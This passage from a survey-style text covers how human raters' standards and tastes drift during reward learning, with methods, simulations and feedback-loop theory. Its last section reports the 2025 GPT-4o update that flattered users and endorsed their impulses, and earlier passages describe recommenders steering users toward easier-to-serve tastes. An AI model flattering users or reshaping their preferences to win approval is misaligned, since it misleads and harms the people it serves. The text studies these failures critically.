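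Developers often collect such links to measure progress. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic updated its models roughly weekly on new comparisons from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers also compared answers from earlier and later kinds of model, which put the models on one scale.

Nie and colleagues compared versions of Meta's character models with an outside reference, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and with the version immediately before each one. Human judges preferred version 3 to GPT-4o 37.4% of the time and version 7 to GPT-4o 46.2% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, version 7 should then beat version 3 about 59% of the time. In the comparisons between successive versions, the newer one won between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. Over the four steps from version 3 to version 7, those rates imply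 that version 7 would beat version 3 between 51% and 60% of the time. The two estimates are compatible, but the one based on GPT-4o is more precise, provided that GPT-4o stayed the same.

Chains of comparisons lose precision because the errors in each link add up. About 60 comparisons between typical deliveries from two neighbouring rounds would measure a one-point gap to within about 0.3 points. Over the four links from round one to round five, the uncertainty doubles to about 0.6 points.

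A reward model can also extrapolate to connect rounds that no data links. If first-round comparisons show that Ruth likes more clearance, the model may assume that the even wider passes of round five are better still. That assumption is untested, and it doesn't help with a new method such as the tray. Nie and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance on the next batch of live chats, so extrapolation would have been a poor way to connect those batches.

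### When comparisons change too

A rater's standard cancels out of a comparison only if it lowers both items' scores by the same amount. It may instead change how much each quality counts. Suppose a rater gives credit for polish and accuracy only up to the level she expects of each. Answer A has 4 points of polish and 1 of accuracy, and answer B has 2 of polish and 4 of accuracy.

| | Credit for A | Credit for B | Chance that she picks A |
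|---|---|---|---|
| Early: expects polish 4, accuracy 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 88% |
| Later: expects polish 4, accuracy 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 27% |

At first, a user choosing between A and B doesn't expect an AI system to be accurate, so she gives B almost no credit for its accuracy. Once she expects accuracy, she prefers B. A reward model trained on equal numbers of her early and late choices would predict that she chooses A 57% of the time. That rate is wrong for both periods, and it implies that she still prefers A.

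Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, simulated a change of this kind by fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 on comparisons dated from step 1 to step 100. An artificial judge chose the more helpful answer up to a certain step and the safer one after it. The standard method, which weighs all comparisons equally, was up to 20 percentage points less accurate at predicting the judge's current choices than a version that discounts old comparisons. The gap was largest when the change came late and reversed most of the choices.

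Son and colleagues also gradually shifted the preferences in their data from one country's survey opinions to another's, for instance from the United States to Germany. The standard method predicted about 55% of the final choices, while discounting older judgements raised this to over 60%. Adding the date to each prompt didn't help meaningfully, so a language model doesn't necessarily learn from dates alone to give older judgements less weight.

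The changes in these tests were drastic. When Son and colleagues switched between two general-purpose judges, weighting all comparisons equally worked as well as discounting older ones until the judges disagreed on more than 70% of the pairs. The evidence on real raters, including Nie and colleagues' batches, doesn't suggest a reversal on that scale. Pooling comparisons therefore probably still works when what raters value changes moderately, although the simulations don't show how well it would work if those values also shifted as the learner improved.

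### More ratings and new raters

Collecting more ratings reduces noise but not bias. In the five-round example with a standard rising by 0.8 per round, suppose each score also has a random error of about one point. With 10 scores per round, the measured gain between the first and last rounds is 0.8, give or take 0.45. With 1,000 scores per round, it is 0.8, give or take 0.04. The true gain is 4, so the extra scores only make the robot's wrong estimate more precise. A few dozen scores of old deliveries in the last round would help far more, because they would show how far the standard had moved.

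New raters may not help either, because they may arrive with the higher standard, as Chatbot Arena's newcomers did. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes rejecting the same pairs of models rose by 11.6 percentage points among voters' first recorded votes and by 17.8 points among all votes. Replacing the voters every month would therefore have removed at most about a third of the rise.

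Replacing raters also makes it hard to tell a general rise in standards from differences between individuals, such as Ruth and her stricter brother, unless the old and new raters judge some of the same items.

### Pooling all rounds or keeping only the latest

A developer who has collected several rounds of feedback can train the reward model on all of them or only on the newest. The newest round reflects how people judge now, but it is smaller than the combined data and contains few of the bad outputs that the learner has stopped producing. A reward model trained without any examples of a mug passing over the laptop may not penalise that movement.

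Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared three ways of selecting a reward model's training data over four rounds of simulated training. In each round, a small language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a much larger reward model stood in for the human judge and chose the better answer in each pair. Wolf and colleagues then trained a small reward model on all the choices so far, only those from the latest round, or a sample from all rounds that was the same size as one round. Finally, they trained the language model to score highly on the small reward model.

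Pooling all the data did best by the judge's scores. The sample did slightly better than the latest round alone, so variety helped a little, but the amount of data probably mattered more. That fits Wolf and colleagues' explanation that larger training sets make it harder for the language model to exploit the reward model's errors. All three options did much better than stopping after one round, which led to negative scores once the language model had moved far from its starting behaviour.

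This result can't show whether pooling old and new choices works for people, because the judge was the same fixed program in every round. Old choices were as valid as new ones, so pooling them added data without reducing accuracy. Son and colleagues' artificial judge did change, and in that setting weighting all choices equally could perform much worse than the alternatives.

The closest test with real raters comes from Nie and colleagues' last reward model, trained on all four batches from late September to late December 2024. It predicted 74–75% of the choices in every batch of finished conversations. But the batches span only about three months, and Nie and colleagues didn't train a model on the latest batch alone, so it is unclear whether pooling the batches improved predictions or merely did no harm.

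Whether to pool feedback from several rounds or use only the latest depends on how fast judgements change and how much data each round brings. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of raters currently prefer accuracy to polish, the true share is near 50%, and each of five rounds contains 100 relevant comparisons. The latest round alone gives an estimate with a typical error of 5 points. Pooling all five reduces the random error to 2.2 points, but if the share moves steadily by d points a round, the pooled estimate lags the current share by 2d points. Pooling is then more accurate only if d is below about 2.2 points.

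With 10,000 relevant comparisons per round, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.2 points. A small project like Ruth's should therefore usually pool its comparisons. A company with many comparisons can lose accuracy by pooling, even when its raters change slowly.

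## Ways to keep judgements comparable over time

Pooling old and new signals mixes different standards, and keeping only the latest wastes data. Several methods try to avoid both problems by putting signals from different dates on one scale or by weighting each one suitably.

### Judging the same outputs again

A *frozen reference* is an unchanged output or model that people judge again and again. Ruth's robot could use one as follows:

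1. Save some early deliveries as clips and have Ruth score them.
2. In every later round, mix the saved clips with new ones, without telling her which are old.
3. Calculate how far the average score of the saved clips has moved since the first round.
4. Subtract that movement from all the scores she gave in the round.

In the earlier five-round example, the robot's quality rose from 1 to 5, but Ruth's standard rose by 0.8 a round, so her ratings rose only from 1.0 to 1.8. If she also rated the same first-round clip in every round, its ratings would be 1.0, 0.2, −0.6, −1.4 and −2.2. Adding the drop in the clip's rating since the first round to the robot's rating in each round gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the true qualities.

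This works if a change in standard moves every output's score by the same amount. Chen and colleagues tested that assumption on the frozen models from Chatbot Arena by correcting each model's votes with the monthly changes on pairs that didn't include it. The correction reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, but three of the 18 models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

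The correction removes any shared movement, whatever its cause, which helps a company find out whether one of its models has changed.

The movement may not be equal for all outputs. Rejections rose at similar rates among the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of pairs, by 1.63, 1.76 and 1.75 points a month. But they rose by 2.12 points a month for pairs of models with public weights and by 1.41 for pairs of dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of this gap may come from the models being on the site at different times. If the gap is real, using references from one group to correct the other would introduce an error of about 0.7 points a month.

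References can fail in other ways:

- On a scale from 1 to 5, a clip that starts at 2 can lose only one point. If Ruth's standard rises by three points, the correction will recover only a third of the change. The saved clips should therefore range from poor to excellent.
- She may recognise an old clip and repeat her old score, which would hide the change.
- An old clip may look worse than usual among much better new ones, because of contrast. The correction would then be too large.
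- If her scores follow the advantage, they fall most in situations where the robot has improved most. A saved clip with the laptop open then can't correct her scores for deliveries with the laptop closed.

The number of reference scores also limits the precision. If each score has a random error of about one point, 25 reference scores per round measure the shift to within about 0.3 points. That error affects every new delivery in the round equally, so scoring more new deliveries doesn't reduce it.

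Chen and colleagues suggest that saved questions with saved answers would be a stricter reference than frozen models. They also recommend publishing the raw figures next to the corrected ones, because users' needs may really have risen.

### Comparing scores given seconds apart

Ruth's standard may move over weeks, but it probably moves little in five seconds. *Pref-GUIDE* relies on this to make use of scores that people give while they watch a program learn. Each score is a number from −1 to 1 for a short clip of the program's behaviour. The method converts the scores into comparisons:

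1. It takes ten consecutive scores, which cover 5 seconds, and the clips they refer to.
2. It pairs each clip with every other, which gives 45 pairs.
3. In each pair it treats the clip with the higher score as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, or 0.1, it counts a tie.
4. It moves the window along by one score and repeats.
5. It fits a reward model to all the pairs, using the Bradley–Terry model.

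Because the windows overlap, two neighbouring clips appear together in nine windows, while the first and last clips of a window appear together only once. The method therefore gives most weight to pairs of scores that are closest in time. In the earlier example of 200 deliveries, pooled scores wrongly ranked close passes above wide ones, but the wide pass would have scored higher in every pair taken from the same round.

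The researchers used scores from 50 people, who had each guided programs in three video games, for 5 minutes in Bowling and 10 minutes in Find Treasure and Hide and Seek. The programs then used the reward model to train without them for another 15 or 50 minutes. For comparison, an earlier system called GUIDE fitted its reward model directly to the scores.

With the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, the new method beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, probably because some people's scores were too noisy even within a window. To address this, a second version fitted a separate reward model for each person and combined the votes of all 50 models on every pair. It did best in every game, and in Find Treasure and Hide and Seek it also beat expert-written reward formulas. The paper shows these results only as curves, so it is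 hard to say how large the improvements were.

The evidence that people's scores shifted over time is weaker than the results suggest. The researchers drew a scatter plot for each person and game, placing similar clips close together and colouring them by score. In most plots, neighbouring clips had very different scores. The researchers also chose eight clips per game from one participant and found a look-alike for each, at least 100 time steps away. The scores of the look-alikes differed widely.

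These plots show that the scores were inconsistent but not why, and the researchers didn't test the pattern statistically. Careless scoring or late reactions would produce the same scatter even if the scorer's standard hadn't changed. Each clip is also only three images long, so two clips that look the same may follow different events, such as a first and a third search of the same corner. A better test would compare pairs of similar-looking clips from the same minute with pairs several minutes apart. If the standard had drifted, scores should differ more within the pairs that are further apart.

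Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence. The programs played worse when the researchers drew pairs from the whole session instead of only from short windows. Ordinary noise can't easily explain this, because it would affect distant pairs no more than close ones. However, clips from the same five seconds also tend to show the same situation, which may make their scores easier to compare regardless of drift.

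The method uses the same window length and margin for ties for everyone, though the researchers acknowledge that fitting both to each person might work better. Short windows also never link the start of a session to its end, so the reward model has to extrapolate to compare the two. And if a trainer's scores follow the advantage, and the program handles the situation in one clip better than the situation in another, the difference between the scores still partly reflects the program's behaviour.

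### Giving old comparisons less weight

Son and colleagues keep every comparison but make the older ones count for less. Their method, NS-DPO, adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model to favour the answers people chose without first fitting a separate reward model. If the current step is T, a comparison from step t gets the weight

γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. In two of their three sets of language-model tests, γ was 0.95. A comparison then loses half its weight about every 13.5 steps, and one from the first of 100 steps has a weight of only 0.6%.

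Discounting is a compromise between pooling and using only the latest round. Take the earlier example of a developer with 100 comparisons in each of five rounds. If the share of raters who prefer accuracy moves by 2 points a round and each round counts half as much as the next, the typical errors are:

| Data used | Random error | Lag behind the current share | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 5.0 points | 0 | 5.0 points |
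| All rounds, equal weights | 2.2 points | 4.0 points | 4.6 points |
| All rounds, discounted | 3.0 points | 1.7 points | 3.4 points |

The method assumes that the total change in people's preferences stays below a known amount, and that every period contributes some data. Under these and some further conditions, Son and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. Halving this limit takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the usual limit when preferences are constant.

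When Son and colleagues' artificial judge moved gradually from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety, discounting older judgements predicted its current choices over 10 percentage points more accurately than weighting all judgements equally. Discounting also matched the standard method when preferences stayed constant. In a smaller artificial test, any discount factor γ from 0.5 to 0.9 gave about the same final accuracy. But for the helpfulness-to-safety data, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer with real raters wouldn't know.

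Discounting can also throw away information that is still valid. After 100 steps, Ruth's early comparisons would have almost no influence, even if they were the only ones that included a mug passing over the laptop.

Discounting older comparisons suits changes in preference that the learner didn't cause. Son and colleagues attribute changing preferences to causes such as new information and social trends, and in that case the latest comparisons are the best guide to what people want now. If the learner caused the change, the latest comparisons are also the ones it has influenced most. Suppose Ruth wanted a clearance of 30 cm before training, but is content with 25 cm after weeks of seeing mugs pass at 20 cm. Discounting removes most of the evidence for 30 cm, the only evidence the robot hadn't affected, and treats her adjustment to the robot as her own preference.

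The robot may also keep adapting to a preference that its own behavior keeps changing. Suppose Ruth tires of any drink she gets every day. After a month of green tea, she starts choosing black tea. The robot gives most weight to her recent choices, so it switches, and a month later she is tired of black tea. If it weighted all her choices equally, it would at least find that she likes both about equally. To learn that she wants variety, it would need a record of what it had been serving when she made each choice, not just the date.

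Son and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case because it concerns how well the trained model suits people at the time of the last comparisons, before they start using the model.

### What raters see and what the question asks

A developer can also try to make the signals more consistent when people give them. One way is to show the rater several outputs on the same screen, so that they apply the same standard to all of them, and ask for a score for each. Unlike plain comparisons, the scores show how good the outputs are as well as which are better.

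In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this with professional translators, who judged English-to-Japanese translations by nine computer systems and one human. The translators marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100, using written descriptions of the scale. A score of 65–80, for example, meant that a translation needed only light proofreading. Each screen showed one to four translations of the same text. To measure consistency, the researchers included some translations twice and had two groups each complete the whole task. The table gives the average gap between two scores for the same translation.

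| Translations per screen | Seconds per passage | Gap between two raters | Gap between a rater's own two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

In one study, people who saw three translations on the screen at once worked 31% faster and agreed with each other more. They didn't become more consistent with their own earlier judgements, which is the kind of agreement that matters most for drift. The study also didn't follow anyone over months, so it shows that side-by-side scoring is efficient but not that it keeps a standard steady.

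A translation's score fell by only about half a point when a stronger one was on the same screen. Showing two translations at once instead of one had a much larger effect, raising the average score of every translator, human or machine, by 5 to 11 points. The weakest system went from 58.0 to 68.7. A company that changed its display halfway through a project could therefore mistake the effect of the new layout for an improvement in its model.

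The most useful screen for handling drift would probably show a saved output next to new ones. Ruth could score a first-week clip beside two from this week, and any change in her standard would affect all three. Nobody seems to have tested this combination over a long project.

The wording of the question matters too. Reward models such as the one Christiano and colleagues trained assume that people compare the total reward within each clip, but people may instead judge how good the decisions were. If a rater switches between these two readings, her comparisons change even though she wants the same things.

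Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to use the question itself to get people to interpret comparisons in the same way. They taught people a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. A clip in which the vehicle collects coins while wandering away can score higher than one in which it heads straight for the destination but hasn't arrived, even though the second shows better decisions.

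One group was asked the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had only nine people. The question about outcomes moved answers significantly towards the total-reward model, though the effect was small. The question about decisions had no significant effect, perhaps because people who got the neutral question already tended to judge decisions. Reward models fitted to the answers led to near-optimal play more often with either of these questions than with the neutral one.

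The method was less reliable in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. Neither of two reworded questions significantly shifted answers towards the intended model, and one of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly shifted them towards a different one.

Teaching people to follow a model worked better than rewording the question, but it took more effort. People who learned to calculate how far a path fell short of the best path followed that rule in the same game but not in a new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the calculation had tired them.

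The approach assumes that the person's goals stay fixed and that the question changes only how she expresses them. That was true in these experiments because the researchers had told people what the goals were. Ruth's answers to a precise question such as "Did the mug stay at least 20 cm from the laptop?" would probably drift less than her answers to "How good was that delivery?", because her expectations would affect them less. But the precise question would help only if the robot's designer already knew the rule that Ruth never stated. And if she later decided that 10 cm was enough, her answers would still be about 20 cm.

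### Correcting the learner after it acts

Some learners keep a record of what each person likes and consult it before they act. Once such a record is out of date, the learner has no reason to doubt it, and so no reason to ask. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, studied this problem in a program that stores short notes about each user:

1. When it gets a request, such as "bring me my favourite drink", it looks for a relevant note.
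2. If it finds none, it asks the user.
3. It acts.
4. If the user corrects it, it rewrites the matching note or adds a new one.

The researchers let the program learn the preferences of simulated users and tested it. They then gave the users new preferences, let the program learn again, and retested it. The household task had 40 users and the online shop had 20. The table shows how often the program chose correctly in each test.

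| Version of the program | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shop, before the change | Shop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Accepts corrections afterwards | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household task, the version that only asked questions did worse after the change than a program with no memory, because it was confident in its notes and had stopped asking. In the shop, it did much better than the program with no memory. Accepting corrections worked well in both settings, and adding questions mainly reduced the early mistakes.

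Liang and colleagues also prove that, without corrections, the number of mistakes can keep growing in proportion to the number of requests after a preference changes. If the user corrects the first mistake after each change, the program can keep to about one mistake per change. The proof covers a program that asks only when it is unsure. A program that sometimes asked even when it was confident could also discover the change, but it would ask some unnecessary questions.

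The main assumption is that people complain when something is wrong. Language models simulated most of the users, and in the shop a fixed rule supplied the corrections and named the feature that made a product unacceptable. Real people complain less reliably. If Ruth corrects one wrong drink in four, the robot will bring the wrong one four times on average before it learns, and if she has stopped correcting it, it will never learn.

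A correction also doesn't show whether a change is permanent. In Liang and colleagues' illustration, a user who likes Coke asks for tea because she is sleepy. The program should add a note about sleepiness and keep the one about Coke, but a one-time request for tea could easily make it overwrite a lasting preference. Because the program rewrites its notes, it may also lose the record of what she liked earlier.

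### Which method suits which change

This comparison should also include COACH, which is designed for praise that depends on the learner's policy, and the methods that simulate a person who is still learning. The table applies when the developer knows the cause of a change, but in practice they often have to guess it and may have to combine several methods.

| What changes | Methods that address it | Main gap |
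|---|---|---|
| Condition, such as tiredness | Pairs of scores from a short window; votes across several people | Careless scores remain noisy within the window |
| Belief about the learner's policy | COACH; saved clips from the same kind of situation | People differ in how far their scores follow the policy |
| Knowledge of the task | Simulating the person's learning; corrections after a bad result | The simulation needs a roughly correct model of how she learns |
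| Standard | Frozen references; pairs from a short window; saved and new outputs on one screen | A standard may rise for some qualities and not for others |
| Reading of the question | Precise wording; training for raters | Only small tests, sometimes with unintended effects |
| Goal, for outside reasons | Discounting old comparisons; corrections after the learner acts | Discounting also weakens old evidence that is still valid |
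| Goal, because of the learner | None of these methods alone | The newest signals already contain the learner's influence |

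## Feedback loops and lock-in

A learner that trains on signals it has influenced can end up in *lock-in*, where its behaviour keeps producing the signals that justify it.

### Three loops

In the *selection loop*, the learner's policy determines what the person judges. In the *standards loop*, the learner's outputs set the standard the person judges against. In the *taste loop*, those outputs change what the person wants.

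The selection loop can lock in even if Ruth never changes. Suppose she gives the route behind her chair a 2 on the one evening when she is tired, while the robot's usual route consistently gets a 3. The robot drops the route behind the chair, so she never scores it again and the mistake is never corrected. Once the robot stops trying alternatives, the loop settles on whatever looked best among those it had tried. If the robot retried dropped routes now and then, it would find the mistake.

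Language models have the same loop when developers train them in rounds, because the current model writes many of the answers that people compare next. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this loop mathematically and finds two possible failures when updates are too aggressive and most answers come from the current model. If people's preferences run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), the model can keep swinging back and forth. If they form a strict ranking, the model can collapse towards an extreme.

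The standards loop settles when the quality of the outputs stops changing, whatever that quality is. Suppose Ruth again scores quality minus her standard, and her standard moves halfway towards the quality of each delivery she sees. If her standard starts at 2 and the robot stays at quality 4, her scores are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on towards 0. A robot that stays at quality 2 also ends up with scores of 0, so the scores don't indicate whether a better route exists. A drop in quality does lower the scores. If the first robot returned to an old route of quality 2 because that route once scored well, Ruth would now give it about −2.

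In the taste loop, the outcome depends on how the person's taste responds to what the robot serves. If Ruth comes to like whatever she gets, her taste and the robot's choices will converge on one drink, but which drink may depend on what the robot happened to serve early on. If she quickly tires of whatever she gets, as with the green and black tea, the robot can keep switching forever.

### A machine that sees only requests

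Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a selection loop with a person who is still finding out what she likes. A *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines, is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options without knowing how much each pays on average. In the assistive version, a machine stands between the person and the options:

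1. The person requests an option, based on what she has received so far and how much she enjoyed it.
2. The machine sees the request and delivers that option or a different one.
3. The person experiences the reward. The machine doesn't see it.

Chan and colleagues call a person and machine *consistent* if their average loss per round, compared with always delivering the best option, shrinks to zero. If the person already knows her tastes and only sometimes slips, the machine can simply deliver whatever she has requested most often, and it will make only a limited number of mistakes. For example, suppose there are two options, the better one is worth 0.3 more, and she asks for it 70% of the time. By their formula, the machine's total expected loss is at most about 3.6, however long the job lasts. On her own, she would lose 0.09 a round on average and pass that total after 40 rounds.

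The same machine can fail with a person who is still learning. Suppose Ruth's usual tea is always worth 0.5 to her. The robot can also make a ginger drink that she has never tried, which is worth 1 to her with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. Ruth is a *greedy* learner, meaning that she always asks for the drink with the best average so far, and she is hopeful enough to ask for ginger once. With probability 0.2, the first one is bad, so ginger's average is 0 and she goes back to tea for good, losing 0.3 a round on average. Later runs of bad luck can also make her give up on ginger. If she keeps asking for it as long as its average is at least 0.5, the chance that she eventually gives up is 25%.

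A greedy person would give up on ginger even without the robot, but a robot that serves her most frequent request fails to correct this lock-in. After the bad first try, she has asked for each drink once. If the robot breaks the tie in favour of her latest request, it serves tea, and tea stays ahead from then on. Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy learner paired with such a robot can be inconsistent in this kind of problem, with one known and one unknown option.

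The copying robot can also do harm. If it had already counted weeks of tea requests when Ruth first asked for ginger, it would serve tea anyway, and she might never try ginger. A robot that obeyed each request would do exactly as well as Ruth on her own.

A machine that explores can correct the lock-in. In Chan and colleagues' proof, the machine delivers each option at scheduled times, which become rarer but never stop, and otherwise delivers the person's most frequent request. The pair is consistent as long as she requests the option with the best average so far more often than any other. After Ruth's bad first try, four scheduled servings of ginger would have an 82% chance of raising its average above 0.5, in which case she would start asking for it. If ginger were in fact good only 30% of the time, each test would give her 0.2 less on average, but the loss per round would shrink as the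 tests became rarer.

Consistency doesn't guarantee a quick correction. If Ruth has asked for tea 100 times before she changes her mind, the machine in the proof doesn't follow her new preference until she has asked for ginger more than 100 times. In the meantime, she gets ginger only at the scheduled times.

Some people are easy to help even though they choose badly on their own. Suppose every reward is either 1 or 0, and a person follows *win-stay-lose-shift*, asking for the same option again after a 1 and a random different one after a 0. With two options that pay off 80% and 50% of the time, in the long run she would choose the better one in only 71% of rounds on her own, and earn about 0.09 less per round than if she always chose it. But a machine that chooses for her can tell exactly what reward she got by comparing her request with what it last delivered. Chan and colleagues prove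 that it can therefore match the best possible strategy for someone who sees the rewards directly.

They also prove a limit on how well a machine can help people whose requests carry little information. For the machine to choose wrongly among four options at most 10% of the time, a person's requests must carry at least 0.8 bits of information about which option is best. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Someone who always asks for tea, whatever she would enjoy most, provides no information about which option is best.

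### Predictions that change what they predict

A program that acts on a prediction, such as a reward model's, can change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions that do this *performative*, and gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default, charges her a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from one fixed source, but in this framework each model θ produces its own data, D(θ). Developers respond by *retraining*, or fitting a new model to the data that the last one produced.

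Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of good model:

- A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data that it produces itself, so retraining would return the same model.
- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error of all, when each model is tested on the data it produces.

The two can differ, as in this version of their coin-flip example. Suppose Ruth would want tea on 70% of evenings, but the robot boils the kettle when it expects her to want tea, which makes her more likely to want it. The real probability that she wants tea is 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5).

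| Forecast | How often she wants tea | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (first forecast) | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Retraining moves the forecast from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, before it settles at 75%, where it is exactly right. The optimal forecast is nearly 7 points off the true probability, but its average error is lower because it pushes Ruth towards tea and so makes her easier to predict. A low prediction error does not show that the outcome suits her.

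Retraining doesn't always settle. If Ruth wanted tea only when the robot forecast that she wouldn't, the forecasts would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, β is how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the error, and γ is how sharply the error curves upwards away from its minimum. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.2 in the tea example. If the condition fails, or if the error curve is too flat or not smooth enough, retraining may never settle.

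*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports more generally that a learner updating as data arrive converges to performative stability if its average loss per round is, in the long run, no higher than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. In the example where the forecasts alternate, the learner can only converge to a mixture of forecasts, because no single forecast is stable.

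A stable point is not necessarily a good one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case where retraining always leads to the worst model available. In household terms, suppose the robot can put an amount θ of spice, between 0 and 1 units, in Ruth's tea. If her liking for spice is z, her enjoyment is θz − θ²/2, so the best amount for her current taste is θ = z. But her liking adapts to what she is used to and settles at 0.8θ.

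The robot starts with 1 unit of spice. Her liking becomes 0.8, so it retrains and uses 0.8. Her liking then falls to 0.64, and it uses 0.64. The amount keeps shrinking toward zero, the only stable point, where her enjoyment is 0. If the robot had kept to 1 unit, her enjoyment would have been 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, even though each retraining was right for her taste at the time. If her liking had settled at less than half of what she was used to, plain tea would have been best as well as stable.

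Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when people respond weakly enough. The distance is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how strongly the error itself responds to changes in the data. In the spice example, this bound is 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it guarantees nothing.

Miller and colleagues recommend that the learner first estimate how people respond to each model, then choose a model with that response in mind. This would solve the problem with the spiced tea, but a learner that anticipates its influence on people can also use it to steer them towards the preferences that are easiest to satisfy.

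### Tastes that follow the recommendations

In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 points of engagement, against 5.71 for a *myopic* one that optimized only for immediate engagement. But judged by users' original tastes, the content they chose was worth −0.08 points under the long-term recommender and 1.99 under the myopic one. The long-term recommender had shifted users toward tastes that were easier to serve. The myopic one shifted them in the same direction, though less, so a learner can change people's tastes without planning ahead.

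Carroll and colleagues then trained a long-term recommender with a penalty for moving users away from their original tastes and from the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the recommendations' value, judged by users' original tastes, rose to 6.21. The penalty depends on which earlier or hypothetical tastes the designer trusts.

These results depend partly on the design of the simulation. The artificial users chose less randomly when they held certain tastes, which created an incentive for the recommender to shift users toward those tastes. Carroll and colleagues say that not every real system will have this incentive, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much such unwanted influence occurs in practice.

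Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model mathematically how quickly a taste can lock in. They represent a person's taste and each item as arrows of length 1. The *affinity* between them runs from −1 for complete dislike to 1 for a perfect match. Each item the person receives turns her arrow towards it if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it, and a stronger reaction causes a bigger turn.

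If the recommender keeps repeating one item, the user's taste converges on that item or on its exact opposite. Suppose her affinity for a video genre starts at 0.1 and the step size, which sets how much each item moves her, is 0.2. Her affinity is 0.53 after ten recommendations and 0.97 after twenty. Someone who starts at −0.1 reaches −0.97 after twenty. The recommender can therefore earn nearly perfect ratings by finding something she slightly likes and repeating it, so high final ratings are weak evidence of what she would have liked best.

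Dean and Morgenstern show how a recommender can keep a user's taste nearly constant. If it alternates between two items equally far to either side of her taste, their effects on it cancel. Dean and Morgenstern's algorithm finds such a mix when the collection of items is varied enough. The algorithm needs to know her original taste. They give conditions under which a recommender can work this out from her reactions, although each item it shows to learn this also shifts her taste a little. They prove these results for their model of how tastes change and didn't test them on people.

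In October 2026, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* extended the theory of the taste loop to models that generate text or images. A model's outputs shape what users like, users' preferences determine which outputs are kept, and those outputs become training data for the next model. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which the estimate of people's preferences changed during training but the preferences themselves stayed fixed.

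### Models that learn to win approval

The best-documented case of training on users' approval involves a language model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT‑4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a test before the release, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released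 the model because of the users' response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

People's existing liking for agreement is enough to explain what happened, and the update was live for only a few days, so this case doesn't show that the model changed its users. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment, and doesn't publish figures separating the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. OpenAI's staff, rather than the people rating the model, stopped the loop. They did so after two days of reviewing early usage and user feedback, and the same kind of feedback had helped cause the problem.

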